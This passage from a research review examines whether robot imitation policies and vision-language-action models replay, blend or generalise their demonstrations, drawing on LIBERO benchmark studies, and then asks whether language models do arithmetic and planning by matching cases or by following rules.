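A second pass can correct some blends. Suppose that a car swerves right, at +1, in 60 percent of demonstrations and left, at −1, in the rest. The best first guess is the mean, 0.2, and the second pass receives 0.9 times that guess, or 0.18. In training, an input of 0.18 would be far more likely to come from +1 than from −1, so the best second prediction is almost +1. With an even split, however, the first guess is 0, so the second pass receives 0, predicts 0 again, and the car drives straight ahead. A real network is less reliable than this calculation suggests, because nearly all its training inputs for the second pass would be close to 0.9 or −0.9, and it would have learned little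 about inputs near 0.18.

Pan and colleagues describe the benefit of refinement as manifold adherence, which means that the policy's actions stay in the space spanned by expert actions from similar situations. To measure it, they find the $k$ training situations nearest to the current one and collect their actions as the columns of a matrix $A$. The error is the distance from the policy's action $a$ to the closest combination of those columns:

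$$\min_c \|a - A c\|$$

When the robot was disturbed so that it entered situations away from the demonstrations, the flow and two-pass policies had lower errors of this kind than regression. Ordinary prediction error on held-out demonstrations was a poor guide to success. With one transformer network on Tool-Hang, regression had a lower prediction error than flow (0.063 compared with 0.080) but succeeded only 20 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for flow.

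Low error on this measure does not rule out blending, because an average of neighbouring expert actions is itself a combination of them. The average of a left-hand and a right-hand manoeuvre has zero error even if it leads into the obstacle. The measure detects actions unrelated to what experts did nearby, which is a different fault from blending. Pan and colleagues give an example from Push-T in which refinement also helped to avoid a collision. A flow policy with more refinement steps planned movements around the block instead of straight into it. Pan and colleagues don't know why refinement keeps actions closer to the experts' than regression does.

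They also considered the lookup-table hypothesis of He and colleagues. They thought it might hold for fairly simple tasks such as Can, but that it can't explain success on tasks such as Tool-Hang, which involve more contact and need more precision. This conflicts with the claim that diffusion policies barely generalise at all, but not necessarily with the measurements behind that claim. If neighbouring demonstrations are 4 centimetres apart, a movement with a similarity score of 0.95 differs from the nearest one by 2 millimetres. That hardly matters when grasping a cup, but it could decide whether a peg goes into a hole. A policy might take the overall movement from one demonstration and adjust the last few millimetres to the scene, and a copying error of the same size would produce the same score.

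### From 1,000 samples to 100,000

If sparse data cause replay, denser data should reduce it. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an artificial task. Each observation and each action has 16 numbers, but only one number in the observation, $z$, matters. An action is valid if its first number lies in one of four separate intervals, which shift as $z$ changes. The action's other 15 numbers are random, so a policy can match a training action on all 16 only by copying it.

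The diffusion policy memorised its data when trained on 1,000 samples, each from a different observation. Given a training observation, it repeatedly returned the one stored action and missed the other three modes. Drawing 100 actions instead of 10 produced hardly any more modes.

With 100,000 samples, the policy almost stopped copying and used all four modes. Each observation still came with only one recorded action, so the policy could only have learned about the other modes from other observations. It had learned a general rule for how the valid intervals move with $z$ rather than a set of cases.

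The policy trained on 1,000 samples did badly on new observations. It still gave essentially one action per observation, but the further the observation was from the training data, the less closely this action matched a stored one. At 58 percent of the new observations, fewer than 15 of 1,000 draws were valid. The four valid intervals fill only 40 percent of the range they span, so a single action placed at random in that range would be invalid 60 percent of the time. Pure replay doesn't explain these results, because the actions were no longer close copies of stored ones. Blending would, but Chew Chia and colleagues did not test which training actions, if any, had contributed to the policy's outputs.

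They also explain why a policy that memorises can't recover the missing modes. For a given observation, let $\pi$ be the policy's distribution of actions, $E$ the expert's, and $D$ the distribution of recorded actions. Let $W_1$ be the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Then

$$W_1(\pi, E) \le W_1(\pi, D) + W_1(D, E)$$

A policy that memorises makes the first term on the right almost zero, so its error is about equal to the second term. That term stays large as long as $D$ contains only one action. The policy can improve only if it stops copying or engineers record more actions for the same observation.

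### Asking the expert several times

Chew Chia and colleagues tried recording several actions from exactly the same state. In their method, vine sampling, they occasionally pause a demonstration and repeatedly ask the expert what to do next. A simulator can reset the scene after each answer. No reset is needed if the expert is a planning program that doesn't move anything while it plans.

On the artificial task, they kept the total at 1,000 samples but recorded 100 actions at each of 10 observations. The policy still memorised, but it now had all four modes to copy and used them evenly at training observations. The share of invalid actions at those observations was similar with 1, 10 or 100 actions per observation. Soh and Lim's bound still applies to a policy that covers several modes, so some invalid actions must remain. A regression policy would suit such data poorly because it would average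 the conflicting actions.

The team then simulated a robot that unloads four boxes from a truck with a suction gripper. They made two datasets of 370,000 samples each from the same 2,000 box arrangements. One used ordinary demonstrations, and the other used vine sampling, with ten answers at about a tenth of the time steps. In one example state, they drew ten actions from the policy trained on each dataset. The ordinary policy approached the same grasp every time, while the vine policy reached three of the four available grasps.

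This variety helped when the robot could simulate several candidate actions and carry out the best one. With 10 candidates, the vine policy succeeded more often and unloaded boxes faster than the ordinary policy did with 100. Adding random noise worked less well. Noise in the processed camera image raised the success rate of this search almost to the vine policy's level, but the robot worked more slowly. Without the search, the policy with this noise failed more often than the ordinary policy. Noise in the training actions added little variety and made the policy much less successful without the search. Random changes to an action don't generally produce another action that an expert would choose.

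Vine sampling took about 30 times as much computation, at 55 seconds per episode on a 96-core machine instead of 1.8. It also requires an expert who can answer repeatedly from the same state, which is difficult when a person is guiding a real robot. Chew Chia and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

### What more data changes

The truck dataset had more than three times as many samples as the artificial task needed for generalisation, yet the ordinary policy still tended to use one mode per situation. The number of samples is therefore a poor measure of density. The 370,000 samples came from only 2,000 episodes, about 185 each, and successive moments in an episode look similar. The truck policy also had to learn from images, where the relevant features are harder to find than the one relevant number among 16 in the artificial task.

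Whether demonstrations count as dense also depends on how similar their observations are in the network's representation. The following table combines the experiments with the earlier analysis of averaging. The tendencies it describes can change with the network, as ACT's blending of sparse demonstrations suggests.

| Training cases near the situation | Diffusion or flow policy | Regression policy |
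|---|---|---|
| Few and far apart | Replays one case | Replays one case, or blends if the network changes its output gradually |
| Close together, with similar actions | Interpolates, usually safely | Interpolates, usually safely |
| Close together, with conflicting actions | Usually picks one mode, with occasional invalid actions in between | Averages the modes |
| Dense, with several modes throughout | Learns how the modes change with the situation | Learns how their average changes |

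More demonstrations can therefore make a regression policy behave worse. With only a few, the policy may learn to pass left at one obstacle position and right at another. As more demonstrations fill the space between those positions, left and right passes occur at positions too similar for the network to tell apart, and it begins to average them. No experiment here followed one policy through that change, but this explanation is consistent with Datres and colleagues' results, in which a regression policy failed to find a safe route even with 1,000 demonstrations.

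The density of training examples can also vary within one dataset. He and colleagues trained large diffusion models on points along simple curves, such as an ellipse. The models filled in the curve where the points were close together but returned individual training points where there were wide gaps. A robot trained on cups across most of a table could likewise adjust its grasp smoothly in the well-covered areas and replay a nearby demonstration in an empty patch. Its average success rate over the whole table would then be a poor guide to its behavior in that patch.

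## How much of what large robot models do is retrieval of demonstrations?

A simple program that looks up similar demonstrations and averages their actions scores close to the best large robot models on a standard benchmark. This mostly shows how little the benchmark requires, because a model could reach the same score in other ways. But when a task changes so that it needs a different action, the models often fail. In most of these failures they competently perform a task from their training, and they rarely mix two tasks incoherently.

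These models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into actions. A VLA starts from a vision-language model trained on large collections of images and text. Engineers add a part that generates actions, train the model on recordings from many robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks it will do.

### What LIBERO tests

LIBERO has 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Researchers usually report results on 40 of them, in four groups of ten called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, and several models now succeed more than 95 percent of the time.

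*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, scenes and goals as the training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, and only slightly. *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training* (Allada, Bhatia and colleagues) found that six of the ten Object tasks always place the target at the same point, although they are supposed to place it anywhere in a 5-centimetre square.

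On one of those six tasks, they tested a controller that used no camera and always reached for the target's average position. It succeeded in 25 of 30 trials. When they varied the target's position over the whole square, it succeeded in 10 of 30, but in all 30 if they gave it the true position. Memorising a location is therefore enough to do well on this task, although the experiment doesn't show that any trained model does so.

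### A policy made only of demonstrations

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested how well retrieval alone works. They stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, each with the action chunk that followed it. For a new observation $q$, their k-NN policy computes a distance $d(q, i)$ to each stored moment $i$, based on the camera images, the robot's position, the instruction, the time since the start and the preceding observations. It compares images using features from a network trained to classify ordinary photographs.

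The policy takes the $k$ closest moments, with at most one from each demonstration, and averages their action chunks $\mathbf{a}_i$:

$$\pi(q) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\,\mathbf{a}_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-d(q,i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d(q,j)/\tau}}$$

Both sums run over the $k$ neighbours. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and $\tau$ sets how quickly they fall with distance. For two neighbours at distances 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 if $\tau = 1$. If $\tau = 0.1$, the closer one has over 99.99 percent of the weight, and the policy effectively replays it.

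The team compared this policy with nine publicly available VLAs on LIBERO and on part of LIBERO-Plus. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, created that benchmark by changing the LIBERO tasks in seven ways: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of instructions, the lighting, the background and the amount of image noise. Grachev and colleagues used 420 of these variants, 60 of each kind. The table shows success rates for k-NN with 13 neighbours and for some of the VLAs:

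| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus variants |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% |
| k-NN, no policy training | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9% | 80.2% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |

The k-NN policy did better than seven of the nine VLAs on the changed tasks, and its success rate dropped the least. Some of the public VLAs, notably π0 and SmolVLA, did worse here than their developers had reported, so the comparison may understate what those models can do.

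### Why averaging works on LIBERO

Averaging several neighbours worked better than copying the closest one. The success rate rose from 78.6 percent with one neighbour to 85.2 percent with two, 89.4 percent with four and 92.7 percent with 24. The one-neighbour policy searches again at every step and can jump between demonstrations, so its score isn't the success rate of replaying one demonstration from start to finish.

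The likely reason is that the neighbours' actions are similar, so averaging cancels out small human errors and rarely produces an invalid action. Grachev and colleagues' full policy also gives less weight to neighbours whose actions fall outside the largest cluster, which should help if neighbours often conflict. Removing this step lowered the success rate by only 1 point, which is within the margin of error. This agrees with Datres and colleagues' estimate that LIBERO has about one mode per situation.

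The good results also depend on dense data. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the success rate fell to 77.4 percent.

To measure how similar the neighbours' actions are, Grachev and colleagues introduced local action consistency. They take a moment $q$ from a demonstration outside the memory, find its $k$ nearest stored moments $\mathcal{N}_k(q)$, and compare the recorded actions:

$$\text{LAC}(q) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{a}_q - \mathbf{a}_i\|^2 \text{ over } i \in \mathcal{N}_k(q)}{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{a}_q - \mathbf{a}_j\|^2 \text{ over all } j \text{ from the same task}}$$

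The score is 1 if the neighbours' actions are identical to the recorded action, and 0 if they are no closer to it than the task's stored actions are on average. Suppose half of a task's actions are −1 and half are +1. A query with action −1 scores 1 if all its neighbours also have action −1. If its neighbours are evenly split, the numerator and denominator are both 2, so it scores 0. Averaging the neighbours' actions is safe in the first case but could cause a collision in the second.

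The team used eight neighbours and averaged the score over many moments. All but one of the image representations they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.88. Representations with higher scores generally gave better k-NN policies (correlation 0.78), but the score didn't reliably rank representations of similar quality. Training the image features to increase the score raised a simpler k-NN policy's success rate from 88.7 to 93.0 percent.

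A high average score, like the average number of modes, can hide a few dangerous moments, so engineers looking for unsafe mixtures would also need to check the lowest scores.

### Do the trained models retrieve too?

Grachev and colleagues used $R^2$ to compare the VLAs' actions with the k-NN policy's predictions at the same moments. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the prediction does no better than a constant average. It was 0.78 for human demonstrations outside the memory. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 for the eight VLAs in this comparison, five of which agreed with k-NN more closely than the human demonstrations did.

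Models that retrieved and averaged demonstrations would produce this result. But the k-NN prediction also estimates what experts do on average in a situation. A model that had learned this average in any other way would also agree with the prediction, while individual people would vary around it.

Another of their experiments suggests that at least some VLAs do something else. The team ran the k-NN policy on image features from inside each VLA. With features from the fine-tuned π0, k-NN succeeded in 17.9 percent of LIBERO runs, while π0 itself succeeded in 71.9 percent. With SmolVLA's features, k-NN succeeded on 69.3 percent of the LIBERO-Plus variants, while SmolVLA itself succeeded on 27.9 percent. If these models worked by averaging neighbours in that feature space, their success rates should have been close to those of k-NN. The experiment used features from only one layer of each model,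 so the models could still be retrieving in some other way.

The best VLA, π0.5, also had different strengths from k-NN. It succeeded on 83 percent of variants with a new object layout and 78 percent with a new starting pose, compared with 67 and 58 percent for k-NN. In these variants the robot often has to change its movement. K-NN did better with noisy images and reworded instructions, where the original movement still works. With only 60 variants of each kind, these differences are rough estimates, but they suggest that π0.5 adapts its movements more than k-NN can.

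### Changes that require a different action

Most LIBERO-Plus variants can be solved with roughly the original movement. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of change. A nuisance change, such as a paraphrase or a new colour, leaves the required action the same. A counterfactual change, such as swapping the positions of two objects, requires a different action.

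LIBERO-PRO includes both kinds. Averaging Chen and colleagues' results over the four groups of tasks gives these success rates:

| Change | Kind | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | Nuisance | 96% | 92% |
| New object appearance | Nuisance | 87% | 77% |
| Objects trade places | Counterfactual | 27% | 1% |
| Different target or goal | Counterfactual | 26% | 20% |

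Zhou and colleagues had already seen models repeat familiar actions when those actions no longer made sense. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the robot still tried to grasp it.

LIBERO-PRO concluded that the models largely ignored instructions, but a bug makes some of its evidence unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that its code gave the robot the original instruction even when it scored the robot on a changed one. With the bug fixed, π0.5 succeeded on between 11 and 53 percent of the changed tasks, depending on the task group. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.5's success rate on the changed tasks at 1 percent or less. The bug doesn't affect the tests in which objects moved but the instruction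 stayed the same.

There is separate evidence that models can ignore instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, it did about as well as before on the Object tasks. But the scene alone usually identifies what to do in those tasks, and removing the instruction only lowered the k-NN policy's success rate from 99.8 to 99.6 percent. On the Goal tasks, which all share one scene, removing it lowered the k-NN policy's success rate from 97.6 to 8.8 percent.

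### Coherent but wrong

To find out what robots do when they fail, Chen and colleagues ran π0.5 on 381 tests in which they had changed the instruction or the scene. They watched each run and classified the robot's behaviour:

| What the robot did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the original task's behaviour | 200 | 52% |
| Carried out another task from its training | 59 | 15% |
| Combined parts of different behaviours | 5 | 1% |
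| Followed the change, fully or nearly | 101 | 27% |
| Collapsed without a recognisable behaviour | 16 | 4% |

The researchers count the first three rows, which make up 69 percent of the runs, as familiar behaviour. A second person independently classified 117 of the runs and agreed on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91 percent of them.

Without two types of test in which the original behaviour could still work, the share of runs that followed the change falls to 10 percent. In the remaining 291 tests, 87 percent of runs showed familiar behaviour. GR00T N1.7 had a similar pattern over all 381 tests but collapsed more often. It showed familiar behaviour in 73 percent of runs, followed the change in 14 percent and collapsed in 13 percent.

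All five hybrids came from the Long tasks, which involve several steps. In one, the instruction combined two objects in a new way, and the robot completed a movement from one trained task and then began a movement from another. Each movement was recognisable by itself, which would not be the case if the robot had steered between the two and carried out neither.

Even if all 16 collapses were incoherent blends, they would make up only about 4 percent of the runs. But the classification can't detect mixing within a single task. A robot that averaged ten slightly different ways of lifting the same bowl would look as if it were carrying out one familiar behaviour. The results therefore don't conflict with Grachev and colleagues' finding that averaging works well, since a policy could choose one remembered task and still blend that task's demonstrations.

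In a smaller experiment, π0.5 used its cameras to guide its reach but not to check which object it was reaching for. Chen and colleagues swapped the object named in the instruction with another, then moved that other object 10 centimetres from the named object's usual place. In all nine runs, the robot adjusted its reach to the new position and picked up the wrong object, which shows that π0.5 doesn't simply repeat fixed movements.

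Other robots have followed remembered movements more rigidly. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Field Intervention*, describe a "memory trap", in which an arm goes to where an object used to be. In their tests of four tasks on a real arm, π0 succeeded in 71 of 80 trials with the objects in familiar positions, but in only 34 of 80 after they moved the target by 5 to 15 centimetres.

Xu and colleagues then added a system that detects when the arm has stopped far from its target. The system moves the arm back to an earlier position, has π0 generate movements from several nearby points, and picks the one that best leads towards the target. With this help, the arm succeeded in 56 of the 80 trials with moved targets. So π0 could often produce a suitable movement, even though it had started with the wrong one.

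### How an instruction selects a movement

Chen and colleagues tested whether they could tell which task π0.5 had chosen from its internal representation of the images and the instruction, which the part of the model that generates actions reads. They took 45 runs in which a changed instruction had led the robot to do another trained task, and compared the representation in each run with those produced by the ten trained instructions in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot did. When they compared the words of the instructions instead, they identified the right task in only 22 runs.

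They then tested whether the representation affects behaviour. While the robot was doing one task, they repeatedly replaced its representation with one from the start of a different task. In 109 of 200 runs, the arm ended closer to the other task's object than to its own, which never happened without the replacement. The same experiment on GR00T N1.7 redirected 121 of 200 runs. Neither robot completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement also removed current camera information.

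The training data can explain why an instruction would select a whole movement. Suppose the bowl is on the left in all 50 demonstrations of "put the bowl on the plate". The rules "reach for the bowl" and "reach left" then fit the data equally well. Training rewards only a close match to the demonstrated actions, so it does not favor the rule that would still work if the bowl moved.

The same holds for flow policies such as π0.5, which learn the average direction $a - u$ from noise to a demonstrated action. Here that average depends on the partly refined action $a_t$ at time $t$, the scene $s$ and the instruction $\ell$. If the instruction almost determines the demonstrated movement, then

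$$\mathbb{E}[a - u \mid a_t, t, s, \ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[a - u \mid a_t, t, \ell]$$

A network can therefore come close to the lowest possible training error without learning how the movement should change with the scene.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve this. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25, 50 and 100 percent of the LIBERO demonstrations. In every group of tasks, its success rate under counterfactual changes stayed at least 34 percentage points below its rate on the unchanged tasks.

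*Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes an extreme example, a real robot whose policy had learned only to open a cabinet. When researchers asked it to place a bottle or close the cabinet, it made the opening movement anyway. It placed the bottle in 1 of 10 trials and closed the cabinet in 0 of 10. When they also gave it relevant recordings of human hands to follow, it placed the bottle in 8 trials and closed the cabinet in 3.

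### Same instruction, different action

Chen and colleagues' remedy, equivariant counterfactual training, adds demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different action. If the bowl is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, "reach left" no longer fits the data. In simulation, they mirrored each scene together with the arm's path, replayed the new movement, and kept it if it completed the task. They also trained on each original demonstration and its counterpart in the same update.

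With the same number of training steps, this raised π0.5's average success rate from 36 to 59 percent when objects traded places, and from 21 to 28 percent when the task changed. In the 381 tests, 48 percent of runs followed the change, but 47 percent still showed familiar behaviour. The official model followed the change in 27 percent of runs.

The new scene must look different enough for the model to tell which action to take. In an early experiment with the Object tasks, the team mirrored the scenes front to back. The main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the camera image, but the correct movements changed. The model's success rate on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. Mirroring the scenes left to right avoided this problem.

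On a real arm, the team compared policies trained on 400 demonstrations each. The standard policy's data came from one layout of objects, and the other policies' data were spread evenly over four. The team then moved the objects and the box to positions that were in none of the layouts:

| Training | Original layout | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
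| Four layouts, with matching demonstrations paired | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Most of the gain came from varying the layout. The four layouts also cover more of the table, so the policies may have interpolated between more positions rather than learned a general rule. That explanation is less convincing in simulation. In the Spatial group, for example, adding scenes helped even though the median distance from a test scene with swapped objects to the nearest added scene was 28.7 centimetres, compared with 6.6 centimetres to the nearest original scene. But these distances are averages over all the objects in a scene, so individual objects may have been in more familiar places.

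The retrained model improved only on distinctions that the new data contained. When the instruction in a Spatial task named a new destination, the official model wrongly completed the original placement in 29 of 30 runs, and the retrained model did so in 3 of 30. But both models still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object. Every Spatial demonstration used the same bowl, so neither model needed to learn that the object's name mattered.

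### What the best models still get right

Current VLAs cope well with many nuisance changes. *CogACT2* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded on 84 percent of LIBERO-Plus variants, including 96 percent of those with new lighting and 94 percent of those with new backgrounds. Its lowest scores were 78 percent with a new camera viewpoint and 74 percent with a new starting pose. Both changes were much harder for the models of 2025. In Fei and colleagues' tests, the earlier π0 succeeded on only 16 percent of variants with a new viewpoint and 7 percent of those with a new starting pose.

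Some recent improvements come from helping a model use a familiar procedure. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives its model a demonstration to consult while it acts, and reaches 85 percent on LIBERO-Plus. Its success rate was 23.5 points higher than that of a similar model without a demonstration when camera viewpoints were new, but only 0.1 point higher when object layouts were new. In new layouts, the demonstration still showed which steps to take, but its spatial details no longer matched the scene.

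An overall score can hide this weakness. *RageVLA* (2026) reports that OpenVLA averages 52 percent on LIBERO-PRO but solves none of the tests in which objects move or the task changes. The best model reported in *APT* averaged 27 percent on those tests.

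## Do language models match cases or follow rules?

Tests in 2023 and 2024 found that language models did arithmetic and planning largely by relying on similar examples from their training. The best models of 2026 have solved problems that had no known answer, so they don't fit that description. It is still unclear how much of their reasoning consists of remembered steps put together in new ways. Many agents use a language model to choose their actions, and if the model depends on similar cases, it is likely to fail in situations unlike those in its training.

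### Removing the nearby cases

A model that has learned the rule for addition should be able to work out 50 + 50 even if its training data contained no sums near it. A model that relies on similar cases should fail. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tested this on five tasks:

| Task | What the model computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | $a + b$, for numbers from 0 to 99 | 42 and 57 give 99 |
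| Modular addition | The remainder of $a + b$ after division by 113 | 60 and 70 give 17 |
| Base addition | $a + b$ in base 9 | 5 and 6 give 12 |
| Linear regression | $a + 2b + 3$ | 10 and 20 give 53 |
| Chickens and rabbits | The number of each animal, from a count of legs and heads | 28 legs and 10 heads give 4 rabbits and 6 chickens |

They fine-tuned language models on each task, mainly GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. As a control, they first trained on a random 70 percent of the questions, and the models got all the others right. Then they retrained the models with a block of similar questions missing. For addition, they removed only the 441 questions, out of 10,000, in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. Each of those numbers still appeared in other questions.

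Accuracy fell inside the hole on all five tasks. The models could still answer questions near its edge, where similar training questions remained, but they did badly towards the middle. The same happened when Hu and colleagues moved the hole, and accuracy fell further when they enlarged it. When they shrank its sides from 20 to 10, GPT-2 got every question right. Accuracy also fell inside the hole for larger models, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and for GPT-2 when the numbers went up to 500 and the hole grew in proportion.

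The models depended on nearby cases, but they can't have been averaging their answers, because averaging would have worked on plain addition. The nearest remaining questions on either side of 50 + 50 include 39 + 50 = 89 and 61 + 50 = 111, whose answers average to 100. But a language model selects its answer from separate symbols and has no built-in way to average two of them.

The test is limited because it compares two models trained on different data. The model trained on all the questions might have learned a rule that the model trained with the hole could not. Hu and colleagues would still call the first model case-based, because they define case-based reasoning by this sensitivity to missing examples. The result therefore shows that learning depended on nearby cases, but not that the finished model looks those cases up.

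### Teaching the steps and the rule

Hu and colleagues also trained models to write out the addition digit by digit before answering, a method known as a scratchpad. These models succeeded when every step had appeared in training and failed otherwise. With the same hole, GPT-2 could now answer 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The first sum requires adding 4 + 4 in the tens column, which the model could learn from the ones column of other sums. The second requires 4 + 4 + 1, because the ones column carries a 1. No remaining training question contained that step, since nothing carries into the ones column.

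The next method, rule-following fine-tuning, put the rule itself in front of the model. Each training question came with a short program for adding two numbers digit by digit. The model learned to quote the line of the program it was applying at each step, then write down the updated values. Hu and colleagues trained on numbers of up to five digits and tested on longer ones:

- Llama-2-7B, trained on about 500,000 examples, got 91.1 percent of nine-digit sums right. With the scratchpad method it got less than 40 percent.
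- GPT-3.5 needed only 100 examples to get more than 95 percent of twelve-digit sums right.

In the remaining errors, the models chose the right rule but made slips in applying it. For example, they sometimes removed two digits from a list when the program called for removing one.

Even a model that follows this rule must remember some facts. Column addition requires the sum of every pair of digits, with and without a carry, which makes 200 facts. Remembering the whole sum for every pair of numbers below 100,000 would take 10 billion facts. Hu and colleagues count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of such facts that a training set of reasonable size can cover. By this definition, the difference between matching cases and following rules is mostly the size of the remembered pieces.

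### Familiar steps in longer problems

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had already found signs of the same dependence in problems with many steps. They studied multiplication, logic puzzles, and a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing two that are next to each other. For each problem, they drew a graph of the intermediate results. For example, to work out 7 × 49, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6, then adds the 6 to 7 × 4 to get 34, which makes the answer 343.

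Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on problems up to a certain size, including about 1.8 million multiplications. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when its training data included the written steps. They then checked which parts of each test problem's computation graph had appeared in the training data. Those parts were significantly more common in problems the model got right than in those it got wrong. This is only a correlation because, unlike Hu and colleagues, they did not remove those parts from the training data to see whether the model would then fail.

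On multiplications of a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size absent from training, 82.3 percent of the correct answers followed written steps that contained at least one error. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that models had memorised question-and-answer pairs. The models may instead have worked out the answers in a way that their written steps didn't show.

They also gave a mathematical reason for the failures on large problems. If a model makes an independent error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, the probability that all the steps are right is

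$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With a 1 percent error rate per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is only 37 percent. The argument assumes that a model rarely recovers from a mistake. That assumption was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it is much less reasonable for a system that can check its work and try again.

### What small networks store

Some small networks do learn an algorithm. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network first memorises its training examples while failing on new ones, and much later in training it begins to get the new ones right. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work by Nanda, Zhong and others on networks that learned modular addition in this way. These networks represented numbers as angles, like positions on a clock face, and added the angles. With 113 positions and $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, a network can do this with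 a standard identity:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

Going past 112 leads back to the start of the circle, so the network gets the remainder without a separate division. This is a general procedure, even though a theorem shows that this network, like any trained network, can be written as a kernel sum.

The amount of data can also determine what a network stores. Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that small networks stored individual data points when trained on few examples, and general features when trained on many. The robot policies of Chew Chia and colleagues changed similarly between 1,000 and 100,000 samples.

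But grokking doesn't always happen. Dziri and colleagues kept training GPT-3 on multiplication for 420,000 steps, which cost $50,000, and it got no better at larger problems. When Hu and colleagues removed some examples from a modular addition task where others had seen grokking, accuracy on the removed examples rose late in training but stayed far below accuracy on the rest. So even a network that can discover an algorithm may need examples from the whole range to discover it.

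Larger models seem to do arithmetic in a less orderly way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) traces it to many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and boost the answers that fit. Suppose that for 47 + 48, one group of neurons boosts answers in the nineties and another boosts answers that end in 5. Together they pick out 95. If one group responds wrongly, the result may be 85 or 94, which looks plausible but combines clues that don't belong together. The model is then closer to blending than to replaying, although it blends partial rules rather than remembered answers.

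Memorised answers and general mechanisms can exist in the same model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes small language models trained on four-digit additions, some with wrong answers. The models learned to repeat the wrong answers, but they still used a general mechanism for addition. Neurons in the later layers then shifted the output from the correct answer to the memorised one.

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) describes a direction in models' internal activations that separates questions that need reasoning from questions that need recall. Shifting four models' activations along this direction improved their accuracy on school mathematics problems, including 5,000 versions with changed numbers. A model may therefore fail at a problem it could have solved by reasoning because it relied on recall instead.

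### Planning when the names are disguised

Researchers can't easily repeat the removal test on the largest models, because they would have to retrain them without the cases in question. They can instead change a problem so that it looks unfamiliar but has the same solution. The best-known example uses Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The disguised version replaces "pick up" with "attack" and "unstack" with "feast", or uses random strings as names. The rules stay the same, so a program that searches through possible moves does equally well on both versions.

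GPT-4 seems to have matched cases rather than followed rules when planning. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that it solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, but only one when the problems used misleading names and none when they used random ones. *PlanBench* (2022), which worded its prompts differently, reports 26 of 600 solved with misleading names and 12 with random ones, and attributes GPT-4's success on the ordinary problems to pattern matching.

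*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a language model trained to plan produced no plans for disguised Blocksworld that could be carried out. The model tended to ignore the new names and write actions from the original puzzle, and these often formed a plan that would have worked there. It was replaying what it had learned, much like the robot that competently picked up the wrong object. If it had blended the two vocabularies, its plans would have worked in neither version.

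Reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate thoughts before answering, did better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 percent of those with misleading names and 37.3 percent of those with random names.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave later models a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems in eight planning domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and made a second version of each with random names. The models could not use any tools. The table also includes Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a 2023 competition:

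| Planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 percent fewer problems when the names changed. But it wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed problems, which suggests that familiar names had reduced the reasoning it needed.

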